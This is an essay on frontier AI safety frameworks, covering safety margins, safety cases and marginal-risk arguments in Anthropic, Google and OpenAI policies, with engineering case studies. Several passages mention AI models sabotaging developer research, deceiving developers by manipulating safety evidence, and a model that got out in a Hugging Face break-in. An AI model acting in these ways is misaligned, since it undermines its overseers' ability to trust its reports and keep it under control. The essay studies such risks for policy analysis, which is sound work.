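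If the rate of progress doubles and the developer leaves the alert at 55, the model that scored 54 could pass 80 after about seven weeks and reach 94 by the next test. The developer might not notice the faster progress until then, because it estimates the rate from earlier tests. Anthropic already plans for a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which its threshold for AI research covers.

One remedy is to schedule tests by progress instead of by the calendar. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes light tests at every doubling of effective compute, so tests come sooner when scaling is faster.

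The calculation also fails when a test saturates, that is, when models get nearly everything right and scores can hardly rise. A month of progress that used to add 5 points might then add only 1. A developer who used the new rate in the formula would set the alert higher, at 80 − 10 − 3 = 67, even though the models were improving as fast as ever.

Google DeepMind's main test of hacking skill had nearly reached this point by November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of its 12 hard challenges, but none of the 13 in a new version. The old set could measure almost no further improvement, and the zero on the new set didn't show how far the model had to go. A zero is also weak evidence that a model lacks the skill, because if the 13 challenges were a random sample, a model able to solve one in five such challenges would still have about a 5 per cent chance of failing them all.

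### Distance from danger without a scale

A more basic problem is that the formula treats every point on the test as an equal step towards danger. A safety factor is a ratio, so it also needs a scale with a true zero. Weight in tonnes has one, and engineers can find out how many tonnes will break a beam. A score of 40 on a hacking test doesn't make a model half as dangerous as one that scores 80, because the questions it gets wrong might be trivial or might include the one step every attack needs.

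It may not even be clear what the scale should measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that developers often don't specify whether a threshold concerns the model's ability alone or what a particular kind of attacker could do with the model. A model might be very close to enabling an expert to attack a well-defended target but far from enabling a novice to do so.

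The Challenger disaster shows how a safety factor can mislead when nobody understands the failure. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case by a third of the seal's radius. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only if the damage were three times as deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. The erosion showed that something was wrong, and nobody could predict how deep it would go on the next flight. Similarly, a developer that sees a model do something unexpected but harmless in a test should be wary of concluding that there is a margin of safety.

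Developers could measure the distance in some other unit. Anthropic tried effective compute, which does have a true zero, but nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes with six times as much of it. Another possible unit is the length of the tasks a model can complete. In METR's template, an example of a risk tier for cyberattacks is a model that solves, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An alert at four hours would give a safety factor of 2. But the length of a task is only loosely related to the harm a model could do by completing it, and if the length models can handle doubled every four months, they would go from the alert to the risk tier in only four months.

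*Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively proposes measuring the gap in terms of probability. A company would set one threshold for the yearly risk before safeguards and another a hundred times lower. If the upper threshold were 1 in 10,000, stricter measures would begin at 1 in a million. The gap would then be a true ratio, and it would apply equally to hacking and biology. But developers can't yet estimate such probabilities well enough to tell whether a model is above or below either threshold.

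Time is probably the most practical unit for a margin. A developer can forecast whether a model might reach a threshold before the safeguards for that threshold are ready, without needing a scale of danger. The EU's Code already requires developers to make part of this forecast, by estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. The forecasts may be poor, but a developer can compare them with what happens and widen its margin if models keep reaching thresholds earlier than forecast.

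Hansson's other principles don't require measuring how close a model is to a threshold. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a form of inherently safe design, although a capable model might work out what is missing or find it online. Independent barriers can also help, provided that the same attack doesn't defeat them all.

Negative feedback is useful because it makes stopping the default, and the default matters a great deal when nobody can measure how close the danger is. A dead man's handle stops the train unless the driver keeps hold of it. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly required a pause in training after a warning, unless the next level of protection was already in place. At Google, an alert leads to an assessment and a plan, so development continues unless somebody decides to stop it.

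### Who decides how wide

An economist might object that a margin is a value judgement presented as engineering. Choosing a factor of 4 over a factor of 2 means accepting more cost and delay for more protection, and the people who would benefit from the product get no say. A wide margin on biological risk could keep a useful model from medical researchers for months. Margins can also compound unintentionally. If three analysts in a row each double a risk estimate to be cautious, the result is eight times too high, and the executive who receives it may not know why. On this view, analysts should report their best estimate and let whoever makes the decision choose how cautious to be.

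The objection is right that somebody should state the judgement openly, but using no margin is also a value judgement. If a test is as likely to understate a model's ability as to overstate it, a developer that acts only when the score reaches 80 will act too late about half the time. That is reasonable only if acting too late is no worse than acting too early, which is hard to believe for biological weapons.

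Developers could answer most of the objection by publishing the best estimate and the margin separately. In the example above, a critic who thinks an alert at 45 is too cautious could then argue that the test error is only 5 points, or that safeguards take a week to build instead of two months. Bridge designers work similarly, because anyone can challenge the standards that specify their safety factors. Google's framework gives no figures for its alerts, so a critic can't tell whether they are too cautious or not cautious enough.

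## Safety as a well-supported argument

A developer that sets a limit or a margin still has to show that its model stays within it. British industry has an established way of doing this. The operator of a dangerous plant writes down what could go wrong, explains what it has done about each danger, and supports the explanation with tests and calculations. Engineers call the result a safety case, and on this view a plant is safe when someone can justify believing that it is.

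*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, when Britain introduced them for nuclear power. Oil companies in the North Sea had to write them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked whether platforms obeyed detailed rules about equipment. But a platform can obey every rule and still be dangerous, for instance if a fire in one area can cut off the way to the lifeboats. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator be required to demonstrate the safety of its own platform. Since the 1990s, no platform has been allowed to operate in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

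The best-known definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence wrote for its suppliers. It describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The limit to a given use and environment matters for AI because an argument that a chatbot is safe on the company's website doesn't cover publishing its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

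The definition uses the word "safe" without explaining it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with not posing unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot on its website, and the underlying model knows enough chemistry to help somebody make a nerve agent. A very short safety case, with invented figures, might look like this:

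| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, nobody without training in chemistry will get enough help from the chatbot to make a nerve agent. |
| Argument | A novice would need answers to eight difficult questions. The safeguards block nearly all such questions, and staff close an account after 40 attempts, long before its owner could collect eight answers. |
| Evidence | In tests, the safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 forbidden questions, and staff closed every test account on time. |
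| Assumptions | The test questions resemble those of real attackers, nobody steals the weights, and each attacker has only one account. |

The evidence would mean little without the argument. Safeguards that block 99 per cent of questions don't establish the claim by themselves, because a patient attacker would have all eight answers after about 800 attempts. The claim depends mostly on the limit on attempts, since an attacker with 40 attempts can expect only 0.4 answers.

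A critic can look for flaws in the assumptions. For example, somebody who opens 20 accounts can make 800 attempts. The test results in the table would still be correct, but the claim would no longer follow from them. If the developer has written the assumption down, a reviewer has a fair chance of spotting the problem before an attacker does, and the developer can start checking customers' identities.

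*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes three arguments that a model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, or it wouldn't try even if it could. The paper adds a fourth for the future, in which developers defer to AI advisers that have proved trustworthy. The chatbot case relies on controls. A developer that treats a model as safe because it falls below a capability threshold is arguing from inability, whether or not the developer writes a safety case.

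### Three companies' wording

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each describe how good the reasons for going ahead must be.

| Company | Wording | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "a strong argument" that people "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" | Recommended to the whole industry for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons |
| Google | "the evidence suggests" that the added likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level" | Releases of models at a tracked or critical level, with a safety case only at a critical one |
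| OpenAI | safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | Release of models rated High, and also development of those rated Critical |

Anthropic has changed its policy in much the way that Cullen changed offshore regulation. Early versions defined safety levels by lists of required controls. Anthropic later found such lists "overly rigid" for future models, and now specifies what sort of argument a developer should make and which attackers it should cover. However, an oil company has to convince a regulator, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the company's own assessment is adequate.

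Anthropic doesn't define "strong", and "significantly more likely" has at least two readings, one relative and one absolute. If a novice's chance of making a working weapon rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, it becomes ten times greater, but the increase is less than 1 in a million. A developer could call that change significant or insignificant without misusing the word.

A developer with no argument at all clearly fails Anthropic's standard. A developer would also fail if attackers had a dependable way around its safeguards, because Anthropic expects a strong case that the safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". A jailbreak that worked for one afternoon might not count, but the trick with 20 accounts would if it kept working for months. Competent reviewers could easily disagree about cases between these. They would seldom disagree about whether a developer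 had installed a control on a list. That is the chief advantage of lists, but a developer could install every control and still be vulnerable.

For models that might sabotage their developer's work, Anthropic drops the comparison and says the argument should show that AI systems "will not carry out sabotage" that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. At first the argument can rest mainly on what the models cannot do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the developer should add evidence from monitoring, restrictions on what the models can access, and signs that they aren't inclined to deceive.

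These are recommendations, so failing to meet one doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. But Anthropic firmly commits to requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In that case, it also commits to delaying development and release until it has such an argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

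Google's verb, "suggest", is weaker. Evidence can suggest something without coming close to establishing it, and the framework doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. The clearest failure would be to release, without a safety case, a model that had reached a critical level. If there is a safety case, the model fails when Google's internal reviewers find the added likelihood of harm unacceptable. Google publishes no figure for this, so outsiders would struggle to show that the reviewers were wrong.

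Google's rule also doesn't require a safety case for the judgement that a model hasn't reached the critical level, though this may be the most important judgement Google makes about it. If the tests underrate the model, nobody has to write the safety case that might have exposed the mistake.

"Sufficiently minimize" is an odd phrase, because minimizing a risk means making it as small as possible, while "sufficiently" only requires making it small enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the phrase gives no guidance about any particular dangerous capability, since sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard for all of them. OpenAI also doesn't specify how confident it has to be that the risk is small enough, so the phrase could describe 60 per cent confidence or 99 per cent.

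For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI's staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a minimum result. They report the findings, the remaining risk and any notable limitations in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards suffice. Otherwise it can ask for more evidence, better safeguards or a more limited release. A safeguard that misses its minimum result would be a clear failure, and outsiders could check for it if OpenAI published the minimums in advance.

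For misuse, OpenAI can meet the standard by showing that it has dealt with "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. For each one, it might show that users can't get the model to help, that monitors would catch them in time, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. Because the standard covers only known vectors, a route such as opening 20 accounts doesn't count against the developer until somebody thinks of it. The safeguards are then inadequate until the developer deals with that route. Anthropic's wording has no such limit, so a developer that overlooked an obvious route would have a weak argument even if nobody had pointed out the route.

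OpenAI is now working towards something closer to British practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may continue. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

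The monitoring system OpenAI described in August already included a precise rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" during training, but it didn't say how strong.

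### If the argument is wrong

In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out how much a possible mistake in a risk argument matters. Their main example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was minute. Ord and his colleagues pointed out that this argument might contain a flaw, and that the chance of a flaw could be far greater than the physicists' estimate of the chance of disaster. They didn't conclude that the collider was dangerous.

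Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at 1 in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the case is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000:

P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The formula also shows which kind of extra work would help most:

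| Change | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| The safety case now puts the risk at 1 in a billion | 10 |
| Reviewers halve the chance of a flaw, to 0.5 per cent | 6 |
| A backup safeguard cuts the risk under a flawed case to 1 in 10,000 | 2 |

As with the bridge, refining the estimate barely reduces the risk, but a backup that still works when the reasoning fails removes more than four-fifths of it.

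Ord and his colleagues distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular situation and in the calculation. Checking the arithmetic finds only mistakes in the calculation. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

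Hansson found it hard to see how a calculation could allow for its own mistakes. The formula partly avoids this problem by using two estimates from outside the safety case: how often arguments of this kind fail, and how dangerous the system would be if this one did. Both may be little better than guesses and could themselves be wrong, but rough guesses can still show that a claim is implausible. Anyone who accepts the estimates of 1 per cent and 1 in 1,000 can't also believe that the total risk is below 10 in a million, however good the safety case looks.

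The second estimate is especially difficult for AI. An engineer's arithmetic error doesn't weaken the steel, but if a model helped produce the evidence and deceived its developer, the argument would be wrong because the model was dangerous. The risk if the argument is flawed might then be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, which would raise the total risk to about 1 in 1,000. Anthropic recommends that once AI can do most of the research behind a risk assessment, analyses of threats from AI should meet "very high evidentiary standards" and consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

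### The Nimrod and the problem of paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft only a few years before. The Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe, and that a careful safety case would have identified the danger.

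Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case became paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and the work was still accepted. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a document like this, which rubber-stamps a decision already made.

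Nancy Leveson thinks the method itself encourages this. In "The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation" (2011), she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will usually find reasons. She thinks they should try to show that it is *unsafe*, and she complains that people have written a great deal about how to prepare safety cases but very little about whether they prevent accidents. AI developers have an extra reason for bias, since a failed safety case may delay an expensive product. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

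Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case *is* a way of collecting evidence, provided that work on it starts with the design and continues until the system retires. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only one step. The Nimrod's history is consistent with this argument. The aircraft had been in service for decades when work on its safety case began, so the people writing it had little to do except confirm that the aircraft was safe. The argument also supports OpenAI's plan to ask for safety documents during training.

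The comparison with engines is imperfect, however. An engineer who chooses a thicker turbine blade knows roughly what the extra metal will do, whereas a developer who changes the training data often has to test the finished model to learn the effect. Good decisions during development still matter, but the safety argument for an AI model will probably have to rely more on tests at the end than the argument for an engine would.

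A second reply is to have someone else challenge the case. 卜 describes such a procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's September guidelines. A team member who didn't write the safety case writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected training as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. The company was still introducing these measures when 卜 wrote.

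This is a substantive answer to Leveson because it gives someone the job of finding fault. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, and outside review can fail too. The Ministry of Defence hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly. A challenger needs time, access to the evidence and the freedom to give an unwelcome answer without fearing the consequences.

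Safety engineers also recommend including counterarguments in the safety case. For every claim, the writers list what might make it false and why they reject each possibility. In the chatbot case, one entry would be "an attacker might open several accounts". A reviewer can then look for missing entries, which is easier than judging whether a polished argument is convincing as a whole. The writers can still pad the list with weak objections, so this works best when a critic writes some of the entries.

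Haddon-Cave went further and suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would draw attention to the danger. For AI, Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the idea was meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That history is a weak argument against having both. A team whose job is to show that a model is dangerous is close to what Leveson asked for, and it would cost little compared with training the model.

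### When a justified belief is false

The designers of the 1954 bomb had reasons for their estimate, but the fishermen were still in danger. If "safe" meant only that someone could justify believing the boat was safe, it would have been safe until the designers learned of their mistake, which is absurd. A good argument entitles a developer to say that its model is safe, and may excuse the developer if the model later does harm, but it doesn't make the model harmless.

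Requiring the belief to be true as well doesn't quite solve the problem. Suppose the chatbot's developer has written a careful safety case and had it reviewed, but nobody has considered that one person might open several accounts. A man opens 20, collects seven of the eight answers, and then loses interest. The claim in the safety case turns out to be true, and the developer was justified in believing it, but few people who knew the whole story would say the chatbot had been safe.

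The philosopher Duncan Pritchard offers an explanation in "Risk" (2015). He compares two bombs, each with a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding. The first explodes if a particular set of numbers comes up in the national lottery. The second explodes only if three bizarre things happen: the weakest horse wins the Grand National by a huge distance, a minor football club beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen chooses to say a sentence of her next speech in Polish. Pritchard thinks the first bomb is the greater risk, because a few lottery balls falling slightly differently would set it off, whereas the world would have to change a great deal to set off the second. On his *modal* account, so called because it concerns what is possible, a risk is high when the bad outcome could easily happen.

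This account also fits the chatbot case. No disaster happened, but one easily could have, because the man needed only one more answer and a little more patience. The account also suggests that a safety case should show both that a disaster is improbable and that it would require several things to go wrong, each a real departure from how the system normally works.

A defender of probability would reply that the two bombs are equally dangerous, and that the lottery bomb feels worse only because people can picture the balls falling. If a terrorist planted 14 million bombs of each kind, each with its own independent trigger, we would expect about one of each kind to explode. A government that could defuse only half of them would have no reason to start with the lottery bombs. This reply seems right when the probabilities are reliable. Pritchard's account also has the difficulty that nobody has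 a precise way to measure how different one possible situation is from another.

But developers of frontier models don't have reliable probabilities, and it is often easier for them to ask how little would have to change for serious harm to occur. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's model had already got out and nobody was watching it, so not much more had to go wrong for serious damage to follow, whatever odds OpenAI's staff would have given against it.

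## Safe compared with what: marginal risk and rival developers

The risk a model adds depends on what the world would be like without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small group of novices has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a biological weapon without generative AI. The chatbots already on sale raise the chance to 1 in 20,000. A developer has just finished a model that would raise it to 1 in 10,000, and a rival plans to release an equally capable model next month.

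The absolute risk stays at 1 in 10,000, but the marginal risk, which is the risk the new model adds, depends on the baseline. The model makes success ten times as likely as it would be without generative AI, and twice as likely as it is with the chatbots already on sale. It makes no lasting difference compared with what will be on sale next month anyway.

### Which baselines developers use

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each use different baselines for different decisions.

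| Developer | Decision | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Whether a model has reached a misuse level | A world without generative AI |
| Google | Whether the risk of releasing it is acceptable | Other public models and their safeguards, among other factors |
| OpenAI | Whether a model is High in biology and chemistry | The tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Whether the safeguards are sufficient | Other companies' models at the same level and their safeguards, among other factors |
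| Anthropic | Whether a model can replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic | Whether to go ahead when risk across the industry is high | The risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems" |

Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk of its own release "is likely low". A Google model could therefore reach the critical level for biological weapons and still be acceptable to release, partly because another company's model is just as dangerous and easier to misuse. Google may also protect a model's weights less strictly than it recommends if comparable public models have weaker security.

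A developer can, without contradiction, use one baseline to decide which models need scrutiny and another to decide what a release would change. But "acceptable" is then easy to misread, because it can mean that a model is dangerous but adds little to an existing danger.

Google doesn't include rivals' models among the factors it lists for judging safeguards against misalignment. A likely reason is that the harm from one company's misaligned model doesn't depend on whether another company's model is also misaligned. A model that sabotaged Google's research would do just as much damage even if a competitor's model might do the same elsewhere.

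A baseline that rises with each new release can hide a large increase in risk. If each new model makes an attack 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous best public model did, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the chance of success is about six times what it was (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). OpenAI compares its models only with those of other companies, so it can't use its own last release as the baseline, but two companies could still take turns raising it.

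Fixed baselines, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, prevent this, but they become harder to test against every year. This is because trials need volunteers who work without AI, and more and more volunteers will have already learned from AI.

### When a rival is less careful

A clause in OpenAI's framework applies if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast isn't enough. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other company's and share information to support that claim.

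If every developer followed this last condition, no two of them could keep undercutting each other, because each would need more protective safeguards than the other. But one developer without such a rule could lead all the rest to weaken their safeguards. If that developer had no safeguards, almost any safeguard would satisfy the condition, and the only real limit would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

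Each major version of Anthropic's policy has given the company more room to loosen its restrictions because of rivals. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI notes that the second version extended the exception to cases where another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

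Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0, in February 2026. It says its earlier policy committed it to making the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its rivals did. It has now turned some of the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to plan for strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless, and now plans for weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

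Anthropic has rules for using a marginal risk argument. If it finds that the absolute risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must publish four further things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it sees in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

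It also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the trust as an independent body that was set up to protect the company's mission and can appoint a majority of the directors. The board's and the trust's approvals are therefore not fully independent of each other, but they are a real check on the executives. The trigger for this requirement is weaker, because Anthropic doesn't define "a major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for judgement calls about what the policy means, and so may decide whether a rule that limits their own power applies.

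An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for AI research.

| Situation | Commitment | Delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
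| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for. For cases the appendix doesn't cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This gap matters more now that Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI research.

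### Why a developer might not pause alone

Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

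This rests on a sound principle, that people should judge a decision by what it changes. If a careful pharmacist stops selling a poison that every supermarket stocks, buyers may just get it at a supermarket, where no one questions them.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if both cooperated. He thinks that if one company paused alone, some companies close behind the leaders would see it as "an opportunity rather than a warning". This isn't enough to make his case, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome the other's pause. He would need to show that those companies would rather race than have a pause that binds everyone.

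A company that paused alone might still alert governments to the danger. GovAI thinks such a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously. Karnofsky is doubtful because the evidence may stay ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused in this "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone might someday be the best option, but doesn't want Anthropic to promise it in advance.

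OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 and still released Astra within a month, which is some evidence that a company can stop part of its work without its rivals doing the same and stay among the leaders. But OpenAI kept some training going, and Karnofsky is concerned about pauses that might last for years.

The marginal argument is weaker when it treats rivals' plans as fixed. A release can make rivals hurry, and a pause may let them slow down. Predictions about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Two developers might each release a dangerous model because each expects the other to, even though neither would have released one first.

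Anthropic's phrase "unavoidably posed" also fits badly with its chief executive's views. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and says the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and governments. If so, companies and governments could together avoid the risk from other companies' models, even if Anthropic could not do so alone.

### Five developers and a 5 per cent risk

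Suppose five similar developers together create a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe over the next decade, with each accounting for one percentage point. If one stops, most of its customers move to the other four, and the risk from those four rises by 0.9 points in total. The overall risk falls only from 5 to 4.9 per cent.

Each developer's marginal contribution is 0.1 percentage points. Under a rule that no developer may add more than 0.2 points, all five pass, and the total risk remains 5 per cent. Their marginal contributions add up to only half a point, so the other 4.5 points don't appear in anyone's assessment, even though the whole risk would disappear if all five stopped.

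A limit on the total would deal with this. If the limit were 1 per cent, each developer could be allowed 0.2 percentage points of absolute risk and would have to cut its present risk by four-fifths. American regulators use a similar method for polluted rivers and lakes. They work out how much of a pollutant the water can take and divide that amount among the sources, so a factory can't exceed its share on the grounds that the river would be polluted anyway.

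For AI, someone would need to be able to measure the risk from each of the five developers and have authority over all of them. Anthropic itself favours this kind of outside oversight.

### Parfit on small contributions

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in "moral mathematics". One of his examples supports the marginal view. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. A woman could be one of the four, but someone else is ready to take her place, and she alone could save ten people elsewhere. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, she should stay, because her share would be 25. Parfit thinks this is a mistake, because all 110 people live if she leaves.

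But Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each act by itself. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot changes whether he dies. On a purely marginal view, nobody has harmed him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it does no harm alone.

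In his best-known example, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit thinks each torturer acts wrongly if he knows what the others are doing.

The five developers are more like the two gunmen than the torturers. The torturers' tiny contributions add up to all of the pain, but the developers' marginal contributions add up to only a tenth of the risk, because if one developer stopped, the others would largely replace it.

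Parfit's argument means that a developer can't escape responsibility for the 5 per cent risk by pointing out that it adds only 0.1 points, but it doesn't follow that the developer should stop. A gunman makes nothing worse by holding his fire, whereas Anthropic believes that it would make things worse by leaving. Suppose its safety research reduces the risk from the other four developers by 0.3 points. If Anthropic left, its own 0.1 points would go but the 0.3 points would return, raising the total to 5.2 per cent. Anthropic should then stay in the industry because it does the most good there, just as the rescuer should leave the miners to do more good elsewhere. However, the estimate of 0.3 points would come from Anthropic itself, which wants to stay.

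A developer can be right to carry on even when the situation isn't safe. In 2023 METR suggested that developers could include an escape clause for when rivals were racing ahead, but it wanted any developer that used the clause to say explicitly that "their scaling is no longer safe". Karnofsky quotes this passage and says he would now tone down some of its language about immediate danger. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still not good enough.

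### Reactions to Anthropic's change

Many critics of version 3.0 thought that Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says that people made career decisions because of it. A defender of the change replied that there was surprisingly little detail about who had promised what. According to the LessWrong page for *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

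The critics' complaint is reasonable, whether or not the new policy is better. The old policy contained an escape clause and Anthropic could always revise it, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Anthropic also describes the old commitment as one that disregarded rivals, which is close to how the critics had read it.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards would be very hard or impossible for one company to build alone. For example, RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect weights from the most determined attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic decided against defining its future safeguards loosely enough to be easy to meet,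 because it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

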